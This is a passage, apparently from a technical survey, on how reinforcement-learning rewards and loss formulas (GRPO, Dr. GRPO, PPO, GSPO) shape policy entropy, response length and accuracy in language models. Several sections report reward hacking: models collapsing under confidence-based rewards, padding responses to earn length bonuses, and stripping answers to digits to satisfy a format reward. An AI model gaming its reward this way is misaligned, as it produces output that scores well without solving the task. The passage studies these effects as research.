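Since entropy usually falls as accuracy rises, it is tempting to lower entropy directly. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *No Free Lunch* by rewarding the model for its own confidence, with no check on whether the answer was right. One reward was the negative of the response's average token entropy, another was its average log-probability, and the third, "self-certainty", measured how far each next-token distribution was from giving every token the same probability. They trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. This is how accuracy on MATH-500 changed with the self-certainty reward:

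| Step | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 58.7% | 59.1% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 64.6% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 56.3% | 51.8% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 53.2% | 52.2% | 67.0% |

In the first two columns, accuracy rises and then falls below its starting value. The training log would have looked healthy throughout, with reward rising and entropy falling, because the reward itself measured low entropy.

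The early gain for Qwen2.5-3B came from formatting. At the start, 291 of its answers on MATH-500 were right, but 31 of those weren't in the required format. At step 20 it had 289 right answers, and all but one were in the correct format. By step 40 the number of right answers was down to 261. (Zhang and colleagues' text says 235, but their detailed counts and accuracy scores show that 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

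Confident responses were also shorter, which helped the model finish within the 3,072-token limit on MATH-500. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes found the right answer and then kept rechecking it until it reached the limit. But rechecking less hurt performance on problems that needed it. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH-500 over 80 steps but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on the 2025 AIME, where the limit was 20,480 tokens.

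In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, entropy at the start of training predicted which models would improve. They blended the parameters of a base model with those of a version trained to follow instructions. Blends with a starting entropy of 0.489 nats or more improved substantially, while those at 0.436 or less barely improved. The high-entropy blends in this experiment probably hadn't yet learned to present their answers properly, which left them an easy gain to make.

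He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, observed the same rise and fall with several rewards based on confidence or on agreement between rollouts. They also proved that such rewards reinforce whatever outputs the model is already most likely to give. Suppose a policy has two possible answers to each of two problems, and gives the right one 60% of the time on the first and 40% on the second. If training makes its most likely answer certain, accuracy rises to 100% on the first problem and falls to 0% on the second. Average accuracy is still 50%, but the entropy of its answers has fallen from 0.67 nats to zero. These rewards therefore help only where the model's most likely answers are mostly right, which may be why Qwen2.5-Math, which was trained heavily on mathematics, kept improving.

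*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong majority answers as the harmful part of training a model to agree with the majority vote among its own answers. Under this training, performance improved briefly and then dropped sharply, and the majority answers had been getting less accurate before the drop. When the researchers left out the wrong majority answers, performance stayed stable.

More variety doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of collapse, in which a self-rewarded model, in the extreme case, gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tests a bonus for varied answers across a batch and finds that the model instead collapses to a different pattern shared between problems, and that the bonus doesn't preserve accuracy. It also cites a finding that self-rewarded training was stable on up to 128 problems but consistently led to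 reward hacking on sets of 512 or more.

He et al. propose using the collapse as a forecast. A developer would briefly train a model on its own confidence, or on the agreement among its answers, and record the step at which it collapses. Models that are more confident when they are right should collapse later, and should also gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike reading entropy from a log, this requires an extra training run, but a shorter one than the full run whose result it is meant to predict.

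## Why responses grow longer or shorter during training

Training reward is directly linked to how well a model answers, and policy entropy to how confidently it answers, but response length is only a count of tokens. It became a popular sign of improving ability largely because of a single training run. Researchers have since found several ways the training algorithm itself can lengthen or shorten responses.

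### The run that made length famous

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI released in January 2025, wrote longer and longer responses to its training problems as its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its work and try other approaches more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. The reward had no bonus for length, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes the growth as a steady increase in "thinking time" that the model developed by itself. The version published in *Nature* that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the same interpretation.

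These figures are now dated, but many people still interpret length curves this way. The interpretation is incomplete even for R1-Zero, because the jump in length at step 8,200 came when DeepSeek-AI doubled the response limit.

DeepSeek-AI also noted that the choice of algorithm can affect length. PPO often subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token for drifting from the original model, so the total penalty tends to grow with length. If the penalty averages 0.0005 per token, a 200-token response loses 0.1 and a 2,000-token response loses 1, which would cancel a reward of 1 for a right answer. GRPO keeps this penalty out of the reward, so it doesn't discourage long responses in the same way.

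### Dividing by length

In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed that part of the growth comes from a detail of GRPO's formula. GRPO averages the token terms within each response before averaging across the group:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\frac{m_{i,1}+m_{i,2}+\dots+m_{i,n_i}}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for token $t$ of response $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in that response. Responses with the same advantage get the same total weight, so each token in a longer response gets less. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 100 tokens.

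The correction, called Dr. GRPO, replaces the divisor $n_i$ with a constant $L$, such as the maximum response length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, so it computes each token's term, now $\tilde m_{i,t}$, from $\tilde A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\frac{\tilde m_{i,1}+\tilde m_{i,2}+\dots+\tilde m_{i,n_i}}{L}\right)$$

For a group with four right and four wrong responses, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, and the corrected ones are +0.5 and −0.5. With $L$ = 1,000, each token gets these weights:

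| Response | GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0100 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.0010 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0100 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0010 | −0.0005 |

Only the differences within a column matter here, since the learning rate can make up for the overall scale.

Suppose a policy has three approaches to a problem: a short one that always fails, one ten times as long that also always fails, and a third that sometimes works. Because GRPO divides by response length, each failure of the short approach lowers the probability of its opening token ten times as strongly as a failure of the long one does. The remaining failures are therefore increasingly long. Among approaches that always succeed, the division favours the short one. It thus lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones, so its effect on average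 length depends on the mix of the two.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two formulas by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH. Under both, responses grew longer as reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after reward began rising more slowly, while with Dr. GRPO their length levelled off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, but its wrong answers were much shorter. GRPO also raised both length and accuracy in a Llama model that had extra mathematical pretraining, and Dr. GRPO again limited the growth in length.

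Dr. GRPO also changes how much weight each problem gets, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Responses grew early in training under both formulas, so dividing by length can't explain all of the growth. It is also uncertain whether the bias affected R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* gives its objective in terms of whole responses and shows no division by length, although GRPO's original formula includes it.

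The problem extends beyond GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. One was the code for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, so the division may have contributed to the growth in length that Hu and colleagues observed. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that the practice came from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless.

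### Averaging over all tokens instead

*DAPO* instead avoids the bias by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token gets equal weight for a given advantage. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, show that this favors whichever side, right or wrong answers, has more tokens in total. For example, if four right answers average 1,000 tokens and four wrong ones average 3,000, the wrong answers together get three times the weight of the right ones, whereas GRPO's original rule weights the two sides equally. As a compromise, they average over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then combine the two averages according to the number of responses in each. In each of four comparisons, the three rules reached peak accuracies within 1.4 points of one another.

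Responses can be very long even when each response's loss isn't divided by its length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with *DAPO*'s averaging and no length penalty. After 320 steps, its responses to the 2024 AIME averaged more than 12,000 tokens, with a training limit of about 16,000. They made only one update per batch, so clipping can't have caused the long responses either.

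### The sign of the reward

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, April 2025) argues instead that wrong answers push responses to become longer and right answers push them to become shorter, so whether responses grow or shrink overall depends on how often the policy succeeds.

Their main argument concerns PPO, whose second network predicts the final reward at each token and so supplies the baseline for the advantages. Let $R$ be the final reward minus the network's last prediction. PPO passes this surprise back through the response, shrinking it by a factor $\lambda$ at each token, so a token $k$ places before the end gets an advantage of about $\lambda^k R$. Added up over a long response, these come to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, however long it is. Dividing by the length $T$ gives the average loss, which training tries to lower:

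$$\text{loss} \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With the common setting $\lambda$ = 0.95:

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, $R$ = −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Right answer, $R$ = +1 | −0.20 | −0.02 |

The longer response has the lower loss when the answer is wrong, and the shorter one has the lower loss when it is right.

This result depends on the final division by $T$, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call an error in PPO software, so the two accounts overlap. Without that division, the total is about $20R$ at any length. The result also assumes that $R$ has the same sign as the reward. If the network predicted failure perfectly, $R$ would be zero and there would be no pressure on length. When $\lambda$ = 1, the formula no longer favors one length over another, but errors in the network's predictions add up over the response. Fatemi and colleagues therefore recommend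 keeping $\lambda$ below 1. DeepSeek-AI found the opposite when training a 16-billion-parameter model on mathematics, where PPO did considerably worse with $\lambda$ = 0.95 than with 1.

GRPO divides by response length, so each token in a longer response has less weight, which is the bias Liu, Chen and colleagues describe. Fatemi and colleagues object that this overlooks the sum, to which a longer response adds more terms, but that affects the response's total loss rather than the weight of each token. Fatemi and colleagues instead explain GRPO's effect on length through the marker that ends a response. After a wrong answer, the update makes this marker less likely at the point where the model stopped, so the model is more likely to continue next time. A right answer makes the marker more likely. This effect doesn't require dividing by length, so it could also occur under Dr. GRPO. It is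 only part of the update, however, because lowering the probability of the earlier tokens in a wrong answer slightly raises the probability of everything else at those positions, including stopping.

### Length on unsolvable and solvable problems

To test their account, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model taught to imitate R1's reasoning, on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response received a reward of −0.5, yet responses grew longer as the loss fell. The link between loss and length is partly automatic, since the loss formula divides by length. The growth in length is more informative, because it happened with no correct answers to learn from.

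GRPO had the opposite effect on problems of this kind, quickly shrinking the same model's responses to fewer than 80 tokens. When every response fails, all the advantages are zero, and only the penalty for drifting from the original model remains. The responses probably shrank because shorter ones incur less of that penalty.

On problems the model could sometimes solve, responses became shorter under both algorithms. Fatemi and colleagues used three sets of four AIME problems, with initial success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%, and in every case responses became shorter as accuracy rose. "Hard" in this account must therefore mean almost never solved, because responses shortened even when the initial success rate was only 16%.

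Training two R1-distilled models with PPO on eight MATH problems also shortened their responses on other tests. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Test | 1.5B, before | 1.5B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 3,718 | 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 10,510 | 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 | 2,936 | 5,674 | 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM (science questions) | 2,597 | 821 | 1,093 | 701 |

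The researchers picked checkpoints with short responses and reasonable accuracy, so the reductions in the table are close to the largest they could get. Both models also started with very long responses, which left plenty to cut.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO encourages longer responses by combining equal credit for every token with scaling by length. Dr. GRPO also gives every token equal credit but removes the length scaling, and its responses stopped growing much earlier, so the scaling appears to matter more.

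### Why GSPO can shorten responses

GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) computes one probability ratio for a whole response and clips the response as a unit. The ratio is a geometric mean over its $n_i$ tokens:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\text{probability of the response under the current policy}}{\text{its probability under the policy that sampled it}}\right)^{1/n_i}$$

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (February 2026), Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also handles images, separately with GRPO and GSPO under the same settings. Its responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

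The researchers' explanation starts with the division by length, which GSPO's update also contains. In GRPO, the advantages of right and wrong answers balance within each group, so their opposite effects on length partly cancel. Clipping upsets this balance in GSPO. The researchers let the ratio rise to 1.0025 but fall only to 0.998, so a right answer, whose probability is rising, has slightly more room before it is clipped than a wrong answer, whose probability is falling. Because GSPO clips whole responses, clipping removes every token in a response from the update. More wrong answers than right ones are removed, and the remaining right answers push the model toward shorter responses.

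The proposed fix, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the division. On validation problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 3,940 tokens after LUSPO and 2,611 after GSPO. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct averaged 11,014 and 6,757. Removing the division therefore lengthened responses here, whereas it shortened them in the experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues. The two results are compatible if wrong answers influenced length more than right answers did in the GRPO runs, but less in the GSPO runs.

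GSPO doesn't always shorten responses. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added *DAPO*'s mathematics problems to the image model's training data, its responses grew longer under GSPO too, which they attribute to the new problems requiring more complex reasoning. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) found that length was hard to increase with GSPO, especially in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Under RLOO, length rose early and later exploded, and much of the extra text was filler.

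The geometric mean also treats short and long responses differently. If the current policy gives each token 1.002 times its old probability, GSPO's ratio is 1.002 at any length, but a 100-token response has become 1.22 times as likely and a 1,000-token response 7.4 times as likely. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that the correction for off-policy data therefore depends on length as well as on how much the policy has changed.

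### Problems, graders, limits and starting models

Average response length can change with the share of correct answers, even if correct and incorrect answers each stay the same length. Before any further training, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model averaged 3,518 tokens on correct MATH-500 answers and 11,519 on incorrect ones. At those lengths, the overall average would fall from about 7,500 tokens at 50% accuracy to about 5,100 at 80%. Switching to harder problems would raise the average, because the policy would fail more often.

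Average response length can also hide different trends in correct and incorrect responses. In a single run with a four-billion-parameter model, *Residual Advantage* (2026) reports that correct responses lengthened but stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while incorrect ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. The reward penalised length only in correct responses, so incorrect ones could grow without penalty.

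Responses shrink if short answers earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that under ordinary GRPO, responses to audio questions shrank almost to nothing, because the model could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning. The division by length can strengthen this trend. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to find objects in images, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages early in training. The division also gave their tokens larger updates, which pushed the model towards listing fewer objects.

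Extra reward terms can also change response length. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with a separate reward for giving a whole number. In one run, the model cut its responses to little more than digits, which earned that reward but hurt correctness. In another kind of failure, the model kept writing until it reached the token limit.

Responses can grow longer even when the grader is inaccurate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used a range of language models to grade answers to professional questions. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, and it rose with every grader used on those questions.

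The response limit affects both the recorded length and what the policy can learn. If a problem takes 40,000 tokens to solve, the reward is always zero under a limit of 32,768. Raising the limit lets the policy earn a reward for such a solution, which may be why R1-Zero's accuracy jumped along with its length. But because GRPO divides by response length, a higher limit also weakens the per-token penalty on the longest failures. A wrong response cut off at 65,536 tokens gets half the penalty per token of one cut off at 32,768. The end-marker effect doesn't apply to cut-off responses, because they have no end marker.

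The starting model matters because reinforcement learning mostly builds on its existing behavior. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" before reinforcement learning. Training made such reflection more frequent. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B became shorter during training on programming tasks, whereas R1-Zero's responses grew longer. The starting models and tasks both differed, so either could explain the contrast.

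### Attributing a rise in length

Knowing the loss function narrows the possible causes of a change in length. The table shows only how each algorithm's weighting of responses affects length, and omits length penalties and the end-marker effect.

| Algorithm | Built-in effect on length |
|---|---|
| GRPO, dividing by each response's length | Lengthens wrong answers, shortens right ones |
| Dr. GRPO, dividing by a constant | No direct effect |
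| *DAPO*, dividing by all tokens in the group | No direct effect, but the side with longer responses gets more total weight |
| PPO with $\lambda$ below 1, averaged over each response | Lengthens after negative surprises, shortens after positive ones |
| GSPO with a wider upper clipping bound | Tends to shorten |

Under GRPO, average length can rise for different reasons. If only wrong answers are getting longer, the division by length is a plausible cause, and the rise is little evidence that the model has learned anything. If right answers are also getting longer, they are doing so even though the division favors shorter right answers. The policy may be using more steps on the same problems, or it may have started solving harder problems that need longer solutions. Comparing lengths on a fixed set of problems would distinguish the two.

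If response length rises under Dr. GRPO, dividing by length can't be the cause. The rise probably happened because longer responses earned more reward. This doesn't show that reasoning improved, because the extra reward could come from a grader that favours long answers or from an easily learned format. A rise under GSPO is somewhat stronger evidence that the reward favours longer responses, since GSPO tends to shorten them.

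A developer can test whether the loss function makes responses longer by training from the same checkpoint with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using the same problems, length limit and reward. Both runs should treat the standard deviation of rewards the same way, so that they differ only in how the loss handles response length. If responses keep growing only under GRPO while reward rises equally in both runs, the extra length comes from the loss function.

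## Whether longer responses mean better answers

If responses keep growing when the loss function doesn't favour length, the longer ones are probably earning more reward. This could mean that the model is solving problems it used to fail. Several well-known runs fit this interpretation, most of them with models that started out writing short answers. In other runs, accuracy improved as responses shrank, or responses grew without any improvement in accuracy.

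### Length and accuracy rising together

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles. Each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out from their statements who is lying. Average response length rose almost linearly from 500 to 2,000 tokens over 1,000 steps. By the end of training, accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. Accuracy on AIME problems more than doubled, although the training data contained no mathematics.

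Other researchers found the same pattern with different training problems. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used up to 35 kinds of logic task, including Sudoku and ciphers. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used questions about where objects are in an image.

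| Study | Parameters | Response length, in tokens | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | 500 → 2,000 | Logic puzzles | 19% → 89% |
| Liu, Fan and colleagues | 7 billion | Rose to about 2,500 | KOR-Bench (logic) | 11.6% → 48.1% |
| Liu, Fan and colleagues | 32 billion | Rose to about 4,000 | KOR-Bench (logic) | 10.9% → 62.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 32 billion | Rose from about 500 | AIME 2024 | 2.1% → 37.1% |
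| Zhou and colleagues | 2 billion | Fell, then rose | CV-Bench (images) | 31.4% → 59.5% |

Some of these gains probably have little to do with longer reasoning. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model scores 38.6% on KOR-Bench without puzzle training, which accounts for 27 points of the 36.5-point gain. The image model started at 0.16% on questions about depth, such as which of two objects is nearer the camera, although guessing would get about half right. It tended to write HTML code, and its responses got shorter at first because training suppressed this.

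The fact that response length and accuracy rise together is weak evidence of a close link between them, since the number of training steps rises with accuracy too. Chen and colleagues raised the length limit from 8,000 to 20,000 tokens during their run, which allowed responses to grow longer. They regard length as an important indicator of successful training, but think it results from better performance rather than causing it.

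### Longer responses without better answers

To test whether longer responses mean better reasoning, Xie and colleagues compared two runs with the same starting model and algorithm. In one, responses became slightly shorter while validation accuracy and reward improved. In the other, responses kept growing, but neither accuracy nor reward improved. The comparison shows that responses can keep growing without any progress, but it can't show what made them grow, because the runs differed in hyperparameters and data difficulty.

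The prompt used in training can change response length without changing accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with a short prompt and once with a long one that described how to reason. The two models performed similarly on the tests, but the one trained with the long prompt wrote shorter responses.

Chen and colleagues also tried to lengthen responses on purpose. In one experiment, they added a length bonus to the reward:

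$$r = \frac{\text{response length}}{\text{maximum length}} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer still always earns more than a wrong one. But when every rollout fails, the bonus would create reward differences for GRPO to learn from, when otherwise all the rewards would be equal. Suppose eight wrong responses range evenly from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Under GRPO's formula, the longest would get an advantage of +1.53 and the shortest −1.53, so the policy would learn to produce longer wrong responses.

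This bonus lengthened responses more than the other four methods Chen and colleagues tried. Accuracy fell with every method except one that rewarded words such as "wait" and "verify", up to 20 per response. They link the decline to truncation, because fewer responses finished within the limit as responses grew, so more questions went unanswered.

When training an instruction-tuned image model, Zhou and colleagues added 0.001 to the reward for each token it generated, so 1,000 extra tokens earned as much reward as a correct answer. Responses became much longer, but accuracy on CV-Bench stayed about the same. In one example, the model kept listing places where a giraffe was not standing, and stopped only when it reached the token limit.

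These experiments show that training can lengthen responses without improving the reasoning in them. They are weaker evidence about ordinary runs, where extra tokens raise the reward only if they help the model reach a correct answer.

### Better answers in fewer tokens

Whether responses grow or shrink during reinforcement learning seems to depend partly on their initial length. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of worked solutions, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. The first version's responses initially averaged 2,254 tokens on the 2024 AIME and grew as accuracy rose. The second version, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, started at 15,507 tokens. Its accuracy also rose, but its responses fluctuated in length or became shorter.

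Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.7% to 39.3% while its responses became slightly shorter. They suggest that training removed redundant steps the model had copied from R1.

Shorter responses can also score higher because they finish within the length limit. In the noisy-grading experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, responses often ran out of tokens early in training. With an accurate grader, the average share of programming tests passed (minus a small penalty for missing code) rose from 0.49 to a peak of 0.90 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.61 to 0.91 for GLM4 9B. The experiments could not fully separate better programming from better formatting.

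Zhou and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned image model without a length bonus. Its accuracy on CV-Bench rose from 55.6% to 66.0% while its responses became short and trivial. Their other model, whose responses grew longer, reached only 59.5%. Accuracy still rose to 65.4% when they froze the language model and trained only the rest of the system. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from how the model processed images, which we would not expect response length to reflect.

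Shortening a model's reasoning can slightly reduce its accuracy on some tests even when its average accuracy rises. Fatemi and colleagues shortened the responses of their two R1-distilled models by training them on eight problems. The models' average accuracy over four tests rose by 1.4 and 0.5 points, but only because their accuracy on science questions rose by 12.5 and 7.4 points. On all three mathematics tests, both models became less accurate, by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

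Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, shortened responses by adding a bonus of 0.5 for right answers within a target length. In their LASER-D method, the target depends on how often the policy solves the problem. About a sixth of responses to easy problems must fit within the target, and all responses to hard ones must. The method updates the targets regularly as the policy changes. They compared LASER-D with cutting off long responses during training, and with a penalty for being longer than other responses to the same problem. All the runs in the table started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, and the averages cover four mathematics tests.

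| Training | Average length, in tokens | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10,177 | 56.9% | 28.9% |
| Cut off at 8,192 tokens | 2,915 | 55.3% | 24.8% |
| Cut off at 4,096 tokens | 1,646 | 49.4% | 19.2% |
| Penalty relative to other responses | 3,085 | 54.7% | 28.1% |
| LASER-D, minimum target 2,048 | 3,059 | 58.2% | 31.0% |
| LASER-D, minimum target 4,096 | 3,520 | 60.3% | 34.2% |

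Three of these methods produced responses of about 3,000 tokens, with average accuracies from 54.7% to 58.2%. So length is a weak indicator of accuracy, even for models that share a starting point. The table also doesn't show that shorter responses improve reasoning, because the LASER-D models had more mathematics training than the starting model. On a 32-billion-parameter model, a variant of the method cut length by 38% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

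Most of the text that disappeared may have been unproductive. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to label the kinds of reasoning in AIME responses during one of their runs. Backtracking fell from over 30% of the labelled behaviours to just above 10%, while the shares for checking results, listing cases and setting subgoals held steady or rose slightly. Words such as "wait" and "recheck" also became less frequent. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME still rose from 28.9% to 31.5%, so treating the decline in those words as a sign of worse reasoning would have been misleading.

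### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Fatemi and colleagues measured answer lengths for four models and found that right answers were shorter on average than wrong ones on every test. If longer reasoning helped, one might expect right answers to be longer. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Model | MATH-500, right | MATH-500, wrong | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong | Science, right | Science, wrong |
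|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 | 1,577 | 3,431 |
| R1-distilled, 7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 | 818 | 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 | 382 | 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 | 383 | 406 |

Chen and colleagues found similar gaps in the R1-distilled models. One with 32 billion parameters averaged 3,619 tokens on correct answers to MATH problems and 10,720 on wrong ones.

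These averages pool different questions, and harder questions tend to need longer solutions and produce more wrong answers. That alone could create a gap this large. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 2,000-token responses that are right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with 12,000-token responses that are right 10% of the time. Right and wrong answers to the same question are equally long, but right answers average 3,000 tokens overall because most of them come from easy questions, while wrong answers average 11,000. Truncation widens the gap because a response that reaches the token limit normally counts as wrong.

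Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. According to Nohara and colleagues, Su and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that accuracy was lower when a response was unusually short or unusually long for its question. Harder questions therefore don't fully explain why very long responses are less accurate. The pooled averages also don't show the lower accuracy of very short responses.

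Even this comparison doesn't show that extra length causes mistakes. A model that goes wrong early may write more because it keeps running into contradictions. Xie and colleagues suspect something similar in their own run, where responses containing "verify" earned higher rewards and those containing "recheck" earned lower ones, probably because "recheck" signals uncertainty.

Difficulty accounts for only part of the variation in length. Nohara and colleagues measured how much length varied among responses to the same problem in the first ten steps of training. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the standard deviation was 110% of the average length, while the averages for different problems varied by only 45%. For the R1-distilled model, the variation was 45% within problems and 50% between them. During a GRPO run, a developer can compare the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same problem, wherever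 a group contains both, with almost no extra computation.

### Too short and too long

Nohara and colleagues then asked which length works best when the rest of the training stays the same. They trained three models on mathematics, and one of them on programming as well, using length penalties of different strengths to get policies with a wide range of average lengths. One penalty, called ALP, gives each response the reward

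$$r = c - \beta\, n \,\max\!\left(a, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the response length, $a$ is the policy's current accuracy on the problem, and $G$ is the number of rollouts. With $\beta$ = 0.0001, a right answer of 5,000 tokens loses 0.4 on a problem the policy solves 80% of the time, but only 0.05 on one it solves 10% of the time.

In many comparisons, accuracy rose with average response length, peaked, then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a length penalty scored 19.5% with responses averaging over 12,000. Picking the luckiest run partly explains the peak, but the same pattern appeared on other tests and with other penalties. It also appeared among runs that differed only in the strength of ALP, so the way the loss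 averages over tokens can't explain it. Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception because its unpenalised version matched or slightly beat the best penalised one.

Runs with very short responses did worse even when they got the same computing time, and therefore more training steps. Their answers were also more scattered, with no single answer dominating. This suggests the policy often stopped before working the problem out.

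Nohara and colleagues found that as responses grew longer, the most common answer to each problem was right more often, even when single responses were getting less accurate. For example, suppose the most common answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, and 90% of responses to those problems agree with it. Ignoring occasional right answers to the other problems, pass@1 is 54%. If longer responses make the most common answer right on 65 problems but only 80% of responses agree with it, majority-vote accuracy rises from 60% to 65% while pass@1 falls to 52%.

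The greater variation in longer responses' answers describes the decline in pass@1 more than it explains it. When the most common answer is right more often, pass@1 can hardly fall unless more responses disagree with that answer. It is still unclear why answers vary more when responses are longer, but each extra step may be another chance to make a mistake or abandon a right answer.

Truncation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the decline. When Nohara and colleagues raised the evaluation limit for one model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the curve kept its shape, and most responses that had exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. A higher limit wouldn't help such responses, but they still count as wrong, so they may account for some of the decline.

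These results compare policies at the end of separate runs, and the best length could change within a run as the policy learns. Still, an intermediate best length would fit the runs described earlier, in which models whose responses started at a few hundred tokens wrote more as they improved, and models that started with at least 10,000 tokens often wrote less.

### What a length curve can tell a developer

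A rise in response length can be ambiguous even when the set of problems is fixed, few responses are truncated and the loss function doesn't favour length. Early in a run, if the model writes short answers, a rise is some evidence of improvement. Later it is harder to interpret, because it could take the policy towards its best length or past it, and finding that length requires an evaluation.

A fall in response length is equally ambiguous, since it can mean that the policy is dropping useless steps, as in the R1-distilled models, or that training is going wrong. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 16 updates per batch, its responses began to shrink and its scores on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME also fell. With one update per batch, responses kept growing and the scores stayed stable. In the failing run, the gap between the token probabilities computed by the generation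 software and the training software also grew. A developer who saw length fall could check for that gap before running an evaluation.

The share of responses that finish within the limit is also worth plotting next to length. If length rises while this share falls, the policy may be losing accuracy simply because more of its responses are cut off. Average length also depends on which responses the software counts. Nohara and colleagues tested a method that trains only on the shortest half of each group. At first it appeared to produce shorter responses than ordinary training, but only because their software calculated the average after discarding the longer half.

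None of these studies tests whether length changes before accuracy does. Xie and colleagues looked for a sudden change in reasoning but found that words such as "check" and "verify" became more common gradually over 1,800 steps. Some reflective behaviour was already present at step 10. To test whether length changes first, researchers would need to evaluate a run every few steps with the same problems and response limit. They could then check whether earlier accuracy scores and changes in length together predict the next accuracy score better than the earlier scores alone.

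## Changes in abilities the training tasks do not test

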